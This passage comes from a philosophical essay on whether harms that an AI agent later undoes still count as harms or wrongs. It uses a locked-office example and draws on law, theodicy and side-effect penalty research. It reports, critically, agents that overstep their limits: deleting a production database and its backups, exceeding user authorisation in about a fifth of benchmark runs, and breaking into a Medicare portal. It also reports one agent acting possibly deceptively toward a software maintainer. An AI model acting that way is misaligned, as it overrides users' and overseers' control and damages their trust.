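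One experiment tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal, and may put everything back in either cupboard before it leaves. Then a person comes in who can't see inside closed cupboards and expects to find things where they were. A robot rewarded only for its own task put everything in the nearer cupboard, so a person who wanted a dish had to take 7 extra steps. A person who never thought to look in a second cupboard couldn't finish. With the new reward, the robot took 4 extra steps to return everything to its original cupboard.

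Two more tests involved danger. In one, the robot's quickest route would knock over a "wet floor" sign, and the person would then slip and lose 10 points. In the other, if the cupboard was left open, the person would see expired food, eat it, get sick and lose 8 points. The robot with the new reward walked round the sign and shut the cupboard. A robot with a similar reward, based on the assumption that people could see everything, did neither. The method worked in all five tests, but Klassen and colleagues had specified the possible human behaviour by hand, and a real agent would have to guess it.

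To see how these penalties treat a false belief that someone later corrects, suppose the agent leaves Ann's door alone. At two o'clock it tells her that there is a fire in the corridor and she must stay where she is. At three it tells her there was never a fire.

Relative reachability penalizes the lie only if the designer includes Ann's beliefs in the state. If the state does include them, and one message is enough to change her mind, the stepwise penalties are the same as for the door, 0.005 for the lie and another 0.005 for the truth. If the designer also models her calm, and it takes two days (288 ten-minute steps) to return, as in Hawaii, the penalty for the lie rises to about 0.47. A designer who assumes that a correction works instantly will get a penalty for the lie that is about a hundred times too small by the formula's own standard.

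Klassen and colleagues' reward can account better for mistrust. Because h contains everything Ann has observed, including both the lie and the correction, V can reflect what she will do as a result. If she now ignores fire alarms, her prospects are worse and the agent loses reward. So the formula could penalize the agent for causing the kind of mistrust that appeared in Hawaii, at least if the designer's model of Ann allows for it.

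Like the group's earlier end-of-task formulas, Klassen and colleagues' method can't account for the hour in which Ann thought the building was on fire. They acknowledge that it has no direct penalty for causing false beliefs, although such beliefs might be bad in themselves, and they list modeling people's beliefs among the open problems. A designer with such a model could penalize the agent for each minute that Ann believes there is a fire, and penalize it more if she is frightened.

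### An hour that nobody can give back

The agent can reopen a door and correct a message, but nobody can give Ann back the hour from two to three. Her employer could only give her a different hour, perhaps by letting her go home early on Friday. That would be a replacement in Goodin's sense, since she could do on Friday what she had meant to do that afternoon. If she had only meant to tidy her files, it might be a perfect replacement. But if her daughter was singing in a concert at half past two, Ann would still have missed it.

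No one can bring back the hour in which a file was missing, or any other past hour. This matters for people, though it may look trivial, because they have a limited number of hours and usually want to do something with them. So a good test is someone who didn't want to do anything with that hour.

Ben has the room opposite. He was going to sit and look at the wall from two until three, and he does so without noticing that the agent has locked his door. The agent has taken an hour of his freedom that no one can return, but he is no worse off than he was before or would have been otherwise. It would be strange for the owner to buy him dinner to make up for it. The value of time to a person therefore depends on what they would have done or felt, whereas money is worth something to its owner before anyone decides how to spend it.

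This doesn't mean that an agent may treat the loss of Ben's hour as harmless. Perhaps there was a 10 per cent chance that a friend would ring and suggest a walk, which would have made the hour worth 30 points instead of 10. Ben loses nothing if the friend doesn't ring, but the agent has to decide at two, before it can know whether the friend will, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 20, or 2 points. The agent may also be wrong about Ben. Someone who looks idle from the corridor may be resting after a bad night, and would notice a locked door at once. If Ben lost nothing and was never at risk of losing anything, he is in the same position as Ann when she never tries the door.

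How much time counts as lost also depends on whether the victim could have limited the loss. Nozick tentatively holds that compensation should cover the loss the victim would still have suffered after taking reasonable steps to limit it. If Ann could have written her report behind the locked door but chose to sulk, the owner would owe her compensation for less than a full hour. If she was too frightened to write, her inability to work was part of the harm the agent did to her.

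A reachability discount also penalizes time, but it counts the time the agent would need to undo a change, not what Ann misses in the meantime. With some settings, the two measures happen to agree. For example, with the inaction baseline, a discount of 0.99 and β = 500, the agent loses 2.5 points for every ten minutes that Ann is behind the door, or 15 points for one hour and 135 for nine. The lifetime version of the counterfactual account gave the same losses for her.

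But under the same settings, the agent also loses 15 points for Ben's hour, and 15 for an hour in which a doctor can't get to a patient. We could choose a new β for each person and each door, but we would first need to know what the hour was worth to them, and then the discount would add nothing.

### Refunds, releases and backups

Real cases are messier than Ann's, and in two of the three that follow, the machine was one part of a system that people ran. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It spread people's yearly earnings evenly over the year, so anyone with irregular work could seem to have been overpaid. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million, which would have come close to undoing the harm if people had lost only money. A royal commission found in 2023 that Robodebt had been neither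 fair nor legal, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle claims over the harm the scheme had done.

A settlement doesn't establish what counts as harm, but people who already had their money back were still asking for something else. Interest can compensate people for the time they spent without their money. At 5 per cent, interest on A$2,000 over two years comes to A$205. Like the reachability discount, it is the same for everyone. Yet someone with savings might hardly have noticed the debt, while someone without them might have spent those two years afraid of the next letter.

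In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph with footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about thirty hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to limit how its police use such matches. His release restored his freedom of movement as completely as opening the door restored Ann's, but no one could give back the thirty hours or undo what his daughters had seen. The payment compensated him for a loss, but it can't protect people who might fear being next, as the new limits do.

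The third case did involve an AI agent. In April 2026, a company founder said that a coding agent had deleted the production database his firm's live service depended on, along with all the backups, in a single call to a cloud provider (Lambert, 2026, *Ensuring proper AI security controls*). Anyone who had classed the deletion as reversible because backups existed would have been wrong, since the same call deleted them.

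Lambert doesn't mention whether the company got its data back. If the provider had another copy, the deletion may have been reversible after all, and on an end-state view a complete recovery would leave nothing to object to. For the people at the company, the harm would depend largely on how long the recovery took. A five-minute recovery would do them very little harm, but a three-day one would leave them apologising to customers, re-entering records by hand and wondering whether the firm would survive, even though the restored copy would be identical in both cases.

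## Rights violated without lasting loss

Suppose Ann dozes off at her desk just before two. The agent locks her door at two and unlocks it at three, and she wakes at half past three. She feels nothing while the door is locked, misses nothing she would otherwise have done, and never finds out. Only Hanser's account, or a generous reading of Shiffrin's, would count the hour as a harm, as in the version where she kept working and never tried the door.

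Most people would probably still object to an agent that locks sleeping people in their offices. Perhaps the agent wrongs Ann without harming her, or perhaps "harm" should cover more than those accounts allow. The objection may also be mistaken, and Ann may have nothing to complain about.

### The nap, the flight and the betrayal

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example of a wrong that seems to do no harm, which Edwards retells in *Harm Principles*. A man enters your house without permission, takes a nap in your bed and leaves. Nobody finds out, and the nap has no discernible effects. Ripstein uses the case against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to use force against people only to prevent harm to others. He thinks any plausible liberal state may punish the man, even though no plausible account of harm implies that he harmed you.

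On Ripstein's view, each of us has authority over our own body and property. You had the authority to decide who slept in your bed, and the man decided for you. Ann likewise had the authority to decide whether anyone could lock her in, even while she was asleep and not using it.

Edwards agrees that the nap is a harmless wrong but thinks a version of the harm principle still holds. If the law banned only harmful trespass, more people would let themselves into houses they believed to be empty, and some would be mistaken. Others would spend money on security or feel less at ease at home. A ban on all trespass prevents these harms. Edwards argues that if the ban is justified on those grounds, even someone whose trespass does no damage acts wrongly by breaking it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects that this distorts our reasons for criminalizing such acts, which we do partly because they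 are wrongs.

Edwards's argument gives a designer a good reason to forbid the agent from locking anyone in, asleep or awake, because an agent allowed to lock in people who look asleep will sometimes misjudge who is asleep. But Duff's objection applies here too. The argument is about other people the agent might lock in, so it doesn't settle whether the agent wronged Ann.

The philosopher James Woodward describes a victim of discrimination who ends up better off. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a flight because of Smith's race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Woodward holds that the refusal still violated Smith's right, because racial discrimination is unfair and stigmatising regardless of how it affects a person's other interests.

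Parfit doubted that violating a person's right matters morally if that person doesn't regret the act. We might say that they have implicitly waived the right, as we would of an unconscious patient who needs urgent heart surgery. The same might be said of Ann, who might well laugh if someone told her about the lock. But the surgeon acts for the patient's sake and has no chance to ask, while the agent acted to make its delivery and could have asked Ann at one o'clock. Other philosophers reply that being glad afterwards shows only that a person is better off, not that they consented. Smith, for example, can be relieved to be alive and still want the ticket agent sacked.

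In the third example, a man's closest friend betrays him for years. He never finds out, and his life goes on as happily as before. People disagree more about this case than about the nap, and many think the betrayal harmed him as well as wronging him. They argue that we mind being betrayed, not just finding out. Discovering a betrayal is painful because it was already bad, so it is odd to think the harm begins with the discovery.

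### Was Ann harmed after all?

Belshaw's *Harm, Change, and Time* (2012) takes the opposite view of the betrayal, holding that a person is harmed only by an adverse intrinsic change or by missing a beneficial one. An intrinsic change is a change in the person, rather than in how other people or things stand in relation to them. On this view, undiscovered betrayal and slander do no harm, except in contrived cases. Events after a person's death do no harm either, though they may defeat the person's interests. By this test the agent did not harm Ann, because a lock turning across the room changed nothing in her.

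Others define harm more broadly. Feinberg defines it as a setback to a person's interests, and he thinks that even a trespass the owner never notices can set back an interest. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that you harm someone if you make them worse off than they were or than they are entitled to be. Edwards points out that any comparison of this kind needs both a baseline and some respect in which the person is worse off. Ann's entitlement to an unlocked door supplies only the baseline. To conclude that the agent harmed her, we must add that violating her rights makes her worse off in itself.

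We could count such violations as harms, and Woodward does something similar when he calls them harms in a "nonconsequentialist" sense. But the word "harm" would then be less informative. The encyclopedia's article suggests that once we know an act violated a right, the main reason to also call it a harm is legal, since some claims for compensation require harm. For a designer, the wider definition would group Ann's sleep with her hour of panic, although the two call for very different precautions. It seems clearer to say that the agent wronged her but did not harm her.

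In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Bowen (2022) tries to explain how an act can wrong someone when nothing bad happens to them, without giving up the popular idea that rights exist to protect people's well-being. In one case, a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, she never does it again, and the housemate's life is exactly as it would have been otherwise. Bowen thinks she violated her housemate's rights, but he doesn't think that being put at risk is itself a harm.

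His solution is that rights protect our well-being in circumstances that could easily have come about, as well as in those that did. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone may never fall, but it isn't safe in the way a ball at the bottom of a hole is. The housemate and Ann were both like the ball on the cone. Ann could easily have woken at twenty past two and found the door wouldn't open.

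This fits Ann's case well. The agent locked the door only because Ann might wake and step out in front of the carts. The lock would therefore have been useful to the agent only if she had tried to leave, and in that case it would have harmed her.

Suppose instead that the agent had a sensor that made it certain she would sleep until half past three, and it locked the door anyway out of habit. If she couldn't easily have woken, Bowen's condition for having a right may not be met, in which case she had no right against the agent locking the door. On Ripstein's view, she still had that right. I find Ripstein's answer more convincing, because a man who was certain you were abroad would still have no right to use your bed. A defender of Bowen could reply that we feel this way only because nobody is ever that certain in real life.

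### What courts do when nobody has lost anything

In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case reprinted in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man entered another's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The appeal court disagreed, ruling that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the damage affects only how much the owner can recover.

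Courts don't extend this to every intrusion. Some protesters and advertisers project images onto buildings without the owner's consent. *Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that two courts have considered complaints about this and both refused to help, because light is intangible and the projections had caused no economic harm.

The legal claim closest to Ann's is false imprisonment, which English and American law treat differently. In *Meering v Grahame-White Aviation* (1919), Lord Justice Atkin said that a person can be imprisoned while asleep, drunk or unconscious. In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), Lord Griffiths agreed that the victim need not know about the imprisonment, but said that someone who didn't know and suffered no harm could normally expect only nominal damages, a token sum that recognises the violation rather than compensating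 for a loss. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many American courts follow, requires that the victim either knew of the confinement or was harmed by it. If a human guard had locked Ann in while she slept, she could probably have won nominal damages in England, but would have recovered nothing in most of the United States.

In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether nominal damages, a token sum, can repair a past violation of rights. Chike Uzuegbunam, a student at a public college in Georgia, was handing out religious leaflets when a campus police officer stopped him. College policy allowed this only in two small areas and with a permit. He got a permit and began to speak in one of the areas, but an officer stopped him again because people had complained. He and another student sued. The college then dropped the policy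 and asked the courts to dismiss the case because only a claim for nominal damages remained.

A federal court can hear a claim only if the remedy is likely to redress the injury. By eight votes to one, the justices held that nominal damages meet this requirement when someone has already violated the plaintiff's right. They relied on the old common-law rule that people can recover nominal damages for a violation of their rights without proving any loss. Without that rule, they noted, the law would protect small economic rights better than important rights that are hard to value in money. They counted even a dollar as partial redress, though it often won't redress the injury fully.

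Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. As Courthouse News reported, he argued that redress must either compensate for a past loss or prevent future harm, and that nominal damages do neither. Law & Crime quoted his fear that courts would have to give "advisory opinions whenever a plaintiff tacks on a request for a dollar". He also pointed out that a defendant could end such a case by offering the dollar. According to *Old-School Intentions-and-Expectations Originalism in the Nominal Damages Case* (2021), Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, agreed that a defendant could do this.

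Uzuegbunam's case is a less pure example than Ann's of a right violated without lasting loss, because he knew what was happening and lost chances to speak. It is still relevant to what undoing can achieve. The college restored future students' freedom to speak when it dropped its policy, but the majority held that this did not settle the claim over what its officers had already done. Roberts's dissent was about what federal courts are for and did not depend on denying the wrong, so it is closer to the threshold claim than to the no-harm claim. A safety test also has a limited job, and a designer could accept that the agent wronged Ann while denying that the test should deal with it.

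### Agents that exceed their permission

Software agents commit small wrongs of this kind quite often, at least in tests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with Emily, who asks her agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She finds that the deleted emails were all promotions.

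Researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, they specified what the user asked for, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the request. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to create 286 tasks from the 44 cases. They ran every task with four language models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

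The test environment never blocked the forbidden action, but there was always a permitted way to finish the task, and the agent could ask a simulated user questions. Another language model judged each run. A human checked 100 of the runs and agreed with the model's judgement on authorisation in 97.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. They also built 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. The rate was 17.9 per cent for tasks with direct harm and 20.8 per cent for tasks without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Over a third of all violations came from tasks without direct harm, so a test for harm alone would have missed them.

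The figure of 19.2 per cent doesn't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation in which some agent had already overstepped. They nevertheless write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one. On the other hand, they counted only the violations they had listed in advance, so they may have missed some.

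They argue that an agent that exceeds its authority damages the user's trust and sense of control, whatever the outcome. This is plausible when the user notices, but if Emily never checks her deleted messages, she will trust the agent as much as before. Anyone who thinks the agent still did something wrong needs a reason more like Ripstein's, that deciding what to delete was up to Emily.

The study also covers only the user's permission. If the building's owner had told the agent to lock Ann in, the agent would have stayed within its authority, and Ann would have had the same complaint. In real cases, the person an agent wrongs may also be someone other than its user. Scientific American reported that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions outside the intended scope in 122 test runs with internet access. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get its code accepted through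 sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real software maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported in September that there was no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. OpenAI's own review found no sign that the agent had deleted any data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported in November that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese,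 called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

For almost twelve weeks, this breach closely resembled the nap case. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for public tips. Staff first saw the email the next day. Until then, nobody in the government knew about the breach, and the portal kept working. An inspector who compared the portal before and after the breach would have found little to report, as would someone who inspected Ann's room at five past three.

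Albanese's two judgments are consistent if an agent can wrong people without doing them much harm. But he had grounds for complaint besides the lack of permission. He criticised the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice, and an agent that can get into one government system might do real damage in another. The incident also led to a taskforce and a review, whose costs came from discovering the breach, not the breach itself. So his reaction doesn't prove that trespass alone is unacceptable, but it does show that even if everybody agrees an agent's effects were minor, that may not settle whether it behaved acceptably.

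### Whether a penalty on states could register the wrong

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability gives the same penalty for Ann's hour asleep as for the original hour. This penalty does not depend on whether the agent wronged Ann. If she had asked the agent to lock the door so that nobody would disturb her nap, the agent would have wronged nobody, but the penalty would have been the same because the door would have been in the same positions at the same times.

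A penalty for expected harm does a little better because, as with Ben's hour, the chance of a loss gives the agent a reason to be careful. But the agent can reduce the expected harm to 0 with a better sensor and still not ask her.

To penalize the wrong, the designer has to include permission in the state. Suppose the state records whether the agent has ever locked Ann in without her agreement. There are now three states: free with a clean record, locked in with a violation on record, and free with a violation on record. Once the agent locks the door, it can never return to the first state. Even with a reachability discount of 1, for which the earlier penalties were all zero, the deviation is now 1/3.

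If the state records whether the agent has acted without permission, a penalty for making states unreachable can apply to a wrong that leaves no other trace. But unless the record also counts violations, the penalty is 0 the second time the agent locks Ann in without asking, because no further state becomes unreachable. Recording the past in the state also makes every unauthorised act irreversible, however trivial.

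A much simpler way is for the designer to deduct a fixed amount from the ordinary reward whenever the agent locks Ann in without her agreement. This works as long as the state includes what she has agreed to. The deduction encodes a rule about permission and needs no baseline or measure of distance.

As with the other penalties, a large enough reward can outweigh the deduction. The agent can then accept the deduction and violate the right anyway, like a college that keeps its policy and pays a dollar to each student who sues. The designer can increase the deduction or forbid the act outright, but a ban needs exceptions, such as when a gunman is in the corridor and there is no time to wake Ann.

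Permission rules also have to cover the right acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The permission categories covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and looking at private data. Five of the actions fell outside these categories, as locking Ann's door would have, and ran automatically.

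The agent must then check the rule before it acts. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents on office tasks in which the same action was sometimes authorised and sometimes not. Nearly all of them looked something up first, but in 32.8 per cent of the unauthorised cases they did damage before they had seen enough to know whether the action was allowed. For two OpenAI models that usually read the policy before doing anything else, the figures were 7.2 and 9.7 per cent. When they gathered enough evidence first, the four strongest set-ups decided correctly in at least 97 per cent of unauthorised cases. These may have been the easier cases, so reading the policy first might help less in others.

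Asking the user also seems to help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6 per cent of the others, though the difference may arise because more cautious agents ask more. Users seem to complain more about agents that overstep than about agents that ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorted failures that users had described, counted 498 cases of an agent doing things outside its task and 81 of an agent asking when it had no need to.

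## Whether later repair justifies the harm

If Emily's agent had put the deleted emails back, she might well have told it to forget the whole thing. People often say this sort of thing after someone makes good a loss. The cancelled-harm claim treats it as literally true: the agent did harm, but the harm no longer counts against it. To see whether that could be right, we need to separate four things a repair might achieve:

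- showing that there was no harm
- reducing the total loss over a day or a life
- discharging a debt, so that the victim has nothing more to demand
- justifying the act, so that the agent was right to do it

Making up for a person's loss, settling what they are owed and justifying the harm are mostly separate matters. If Ann wins a prize worth 15 points on her way home, her day adds up to 100 again, but the owner owes her as much as before. If he apologises instead and she accepts, he may owe her nothing more, although her day still adds up to 85. A man who takes your car for the afternoon and returns it with a full tank and a fair payment may owe you nothing more, but he still shouldn't have taken it.

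Someone can also act rightly and still owe compensation to the person they harmed. Schauer (2022) observes that when the American government takes someone's land to build a road, school or hospital, it owes the owner compensation even if it was right to take the land. Schauer finds it puzzling that the law so rarely requires compensation when people are rightfully deprived of other rights.

It is hard to support the claim that later repair cancels the harm on any of these accounts. If the repair showed that there was no harm, there would be nothing to cancel. If it reduces the total harm, the pro tanto harm is unchanged, as with Ann's dinner. If it settles what the agent owes her, it changes what she can demand, but not whether the agent should have locked her in.

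A later repair can't justify the act because it comes too late. If the agent was right to lock Ann in at two o'clock, it was right then, before it had repaired anything. At that point it could only expect to let her out later. That expectation can matter, since with a gunman in the corridor, locking her in for an hour is easier to defend than locking her in for a week. But the justification for locking the door is the danger from the gunman, and the prospect of release only reduces the harm that needs justifying.

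### Gold from the air

Perhaps a repair could justify the harm if it left the victim better off. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Shiffrin describes a rich man who wants to give gold to the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit them or send a message, so he flies over and drops bars worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone. One bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits he is better off overall, but he doubts he would have agreed to the risk if asked.

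Shiffrin thinks the rich man owes the injured man an apology and compensation for his broken arm. She contrasts this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious person's arm to save them from something worse. In her later article, she adds that a patient may be glad of a benefit forced on her and still be entitled to compensation for the harm that came with it, whereas the rescued person can't reasonably ask for any. On her view, inflicting a lesser harm without consent can be justified if it prevents a greater one, but not if it only provides a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't rescue anyone from a bad condition.

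A dinner worth 20 points wouldn't justify locking Ann in, even though it brings her day's total to 105 points, because the dinner is a pure benefit. Locking her in might be justified if it saved her from a falling ceiling panel.

Defenders of overall comparison have several replies. One is to judge the blow separately from the decision to drop the gold. The decision left the man better off, but the blow left him worse off, because a bar that missed him would have landed at his feet. The blow therefore counts as a harm on the counterfactual account. This reply works for the original case, but not if a bar that missed him would have rolled into the sea.

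They can also explain the complaint without giving harm any special weight. The rich man exposed people to a serious risk without their consent, because a bar of gold can kill. Shiffrin doubts that autonomy is the whole explanation. She borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which people would sacrifice their own health to build a religious monument. Donors may reasonably give them food instead of paying for the monument. Doing so doesn't override anyone's rights, but it still puts relieving harm ahead of providing a benefit the recipients want more.

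A third reply is that the rich man did nothing wrong. Five million dollars is a lot for a broken arm, and many people would take the deal. This reply is strongest when the benefit is enormous and nobody can ask the victim first. Shiffrin mentions weaker versions of her principle, including one that allows harming someone to benefit them if the benefactor has a good motive and accepts liability for the harm. These points do little to justify what the agent in Ann's building did, since it was moving equipment and could have sent her a message.

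### What damages are for

Law students usually learn that damages should make it as if the wrong had never happened. In *As if it had never happened*, Ripstein (2007) raises the problem that if money could make an injured person whole, injuring someone and then paying them would seem just as good as not injuring them. An agent that repaired everything it broke would then be as good as one that never broke anything.

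Ripstein's solution starts from the view that your rights to your body and property entitle you to have certain means available for your own choices. Someone who breaks your window causes you a loss, but you still have as much right to an intact window as you did before. Damages give you back the means you were entitled to all along. They differ from a price because collecting them relies on your still having the right, which you would have given up by selling the window.

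Ann therefore had a right to leave her room throughout the hour, including while the door was locked. Opening the door gave her back the ability to leave, and a payment could substitute for what she would have done with the hour. Neither means the agent was allowed to lock her in. Ripstein writes that the remedy "serves to repair the damage, not to license it".

This also explains why courts sometimes let a victim claim the wrongdoer's gain instead of her own loss, even though she may then end up better off than if nothing had happened. That is hard to explain if damages only replace losses. For Ripstein, both remedies respond to the same wrong, so the victim can choose between them.

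Ripstein thinks that damages make it as if the wrong had never happened, but he means this as a claim about what the parties owe each other. Although his title sounds like the claim that later repair cancels a harm, he doesn't deny that the suffering mattered or that money fails to undo terrible things.

The journalist Elizabeth Bruenig describes the law as requiring a wrongdoer to buy the damage from the victim as if it were a piece of property. Payment satisfies the victim's claim, "or at least" exhausts it, but does not restore what the victim lost. Bruenig credits the philosopher Agnes Callard with pointing out the problem that if nothing can redress a harm, the victim is permanently justified in seeking revenge. This is one reason to treat a paid debt as settled. Ann and the owner have to go on sharing a building, and at some point she should probably stop bringing up the harm, but the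 owner still has good reason to change the agent's instructions.

Victims can be owed compensation even when the act was right and left them better off. *Compensating beneficiaries* (Eggert, 2024) discusses soldiers who stop a massacre and injure some of the people they rescue. Those people might have died without the rescue, so an ordinary counterfactual comparison shows no loss to compensate. Eggert argues that in some cases we should instead compare what happened with what agents ought to have done. She adds that the rescuers need not be the ones who pay.

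The same approach helps with the agent's backup plan to lock Ann in for three hours, which made the single hour look like a benefit. The agent ought not to have locked her in at all, so compensation should be measured against her free day, and she is 15 points short again. The owner would have to pay, since the agent has no money.

### Compensation in the next life

Philosophers of religion have argued over a much larger version of this question, which is why a good and all-powerful God would permit so much suffering. One answer is that he will compensate the sufferers in an afterlife. Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, objects that compensation doesn't justify permitting the suffering, just as paying you afterward doesn't justify my harming you. He argues that the harm must have some necessary connection to the good that is supposed to justify it.

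*Assessing a Revised Compensation Theodicy* describes a kidnapper who tortures his victim while promising to compensate him on release, which is uncomfortably close to how a badly designed agent might act. The torture was unjust however much he compensates the victim. The paper responds to Seyyed Jaaber Mousavirad, who believes in compensation after death but agrees that compensation alone justifies nothing. He thinks it justifies an evil only if the evil also produces some good in this life, even a small one that goes to somebody else. The paper therefore adds that the kidnapper posts pictures of the torture online, which prompts a few outraged viewers to strengthen their characters. It is hard to believe that this makes the torture any more justified.

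Maitzen requires a stronger connection than the counterfactual account, under which it was enough that the locked door led to Ann's dinner. But the owner could have taken her to dinner without anyone locking her in, so her confinement wasn't necessary for it.

Maitzen also argues that if all undeserved suffering ultimately benefited the sufferer, we would have no duty to prevent it, except perhaps because God told us to. He compares such suffering to a painful vaccination that always does more good than harm. Suppose a colleague walks past at five past two and hears Ann banging on the door. He knows the owner will buy her the dinner worth 20 points, but only if she stays in for the full hour. By Maitzen's reasoning, the colleague would have no duty to let her out.

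Gellman (2010), in *On God, Suffering, and Theodical Individualism*, rejects this step, arguing that a net benefit to the sufferer isn't enough to override our duty to prevent suffering. The benefit must far outweigh the suffering. It must also either far exceed what the person would have had without the suffering, or at least match that while doing significant good overall. A gain of five points on Ann's day would not qualify, so the colleague should open the door. *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?* likewise finds it implausible that a net benefit to the person affected rules out a duty to prevent an act.

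A weak point in Gellman's own defence of God is his assumption that God will bring each person to the same level of good whether or not they suffer on a particular occasion. Maitzen answers that if the good would have come anyway, it can't explain why God was justified in permitting the suffering.

Mawson (2011), in *Theodical Individualism*, challenges Maitzen with the case of an officer leading his platoon through dangerous country. The group will be safest if one man walks ahead. Nobody volunteers, so the officer has the men draw lots and orders the loser forward. That man is frightened and badly wounded and gains nothing, yet the officer seems to have acted rightly. Maitzen attributes such cases to human limitations that God doesn't share, but software agents have limitations too. If paramedics needed a clear corridor to reach a dying man and there was no time to explain this to Ann,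 the agent might be right to lock her in for the sake of others.

So a benefit to the victim isn't always enough to justify harming them, and it isn't always necessary. In the paramedics' case, the dying man's need justifies locking the door. Ann could still ask for an apology or a dinner afterwards, but the agent would have been right even if she got neither.

### Redeeming a bad hour

Money and dinners are a poor basis for the cancelled-harm claim because they only add something good to a life that still contains the bad hour. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argues that later events can do more than this. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by lasting happiness. One divorces, marries someone else, and regards the ten years as a dead loss. The other stays, and the troubled years help to make the marriage a good one.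 The two could be equally well off at every moment, yet Velleman thinks the second life may be better because its bad years contributed to the later happiness.

Velleman concludes that the value of a life isn't the sum of the value of its moments. If it were, an unhappy childhood would permanently lower the best total a person could reach, and we don't read the early chapters of a biography that way. Learning from a misfortune would also be no better than learning something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. Velleman thinks learning from a misfortune redeems it, whereas learning from the encyclopedia merely offsets it. He describes the costs of a redeemed misfortune as somehow "cancelled entirely from the accounts".

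This is a change in the misfortune's significance. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) describes this as a change in how we can truthfully evaluate the event and in which emotions about it are appropriate. Some philosophers think this matters less than Velleman supposes. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, adds up the good and bad in a life and counts the life's story only where it affects the person's experience.

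Even if Velleman is right, his claim is about the value of a life or a long stretch of it. He holds that a person's past daily welfare is "beyond alteration", and that the bad years of the two marriages were equally bad at the time. Ann's hour would still be worth −5 if she later redeemed it. We could only say that it no longer made her day or life worse in the way it once did.

Repairing the harm by opening the door doesn't seem to be enough to bring this about, since it only ends the bad hour. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, explains more exactly what is missing. In one example, a songwriter gives up a great deal for her music but never succeeds. She takes a job in a coffee shop, where she meets a man who shares her love of the outdoors. Her sacrifice led to the relationship, but the relationship doesn't redeem it, because music plays no part in what they have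 together. Another person learns from a failed marriage that he handles conflict badly, and the lesson later helps him build a successful career. This partly redeems the marriage.

According to Liu, something in the person, usually a lesson, has to link the bad event to the good one. It must concern what caused the bad event or made it bad, and it must help produce the later good or be part of what is good about it. Even then, Liu claims only that the bad event counts for less in the person's life, not that it stops counting.

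By this standard, Ann's dinner doesn't redeem the hour. But suppose she discovers during the hour how badly she copes with enclosed spaces, then gets help, and can finally take the underground to see her daughter. That might redeem the hour, if people can redeem events they didn't bring about. Liu thinks they can, but leaves the full argument for another paper. Ann would have done most of the work, and it would be odd for the agent to take credit.

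The one who did the harm can sometimes contribute more than this. In Velleman's happier marriage, the couple who caused the trouble also put it right, which is partly why the bad years count as the beginning of something. Encarnacion's ideal of "resilient repair" is to leave things better than before without hiding the damage, as in the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery with gold. If the owner asked Ann to help rewrite the agent's rules, and the building became a better place to work, she might come to see the hour differently.

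She would have to reach that view herself, though. Encarnacion recounts how the philosopher Susan Brison, who survived a rape and attempted murder, found it insulting when people assured her that the experience would make her stronger. She later came to agree that a survivor's life could in some ways be better, but that gave her attacker no defence. A later benefit can redeem an event in the victim's life without changing how we should judge the person who did it.

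### Accidents and plans

So far the agent has always known that it was locking Ann in. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor reports that the room is empty. The agent locks the door at two, finds out at three that Ann is inside, and lets her out at once. She is still locked in for an hour, and the door's log is the same as before.

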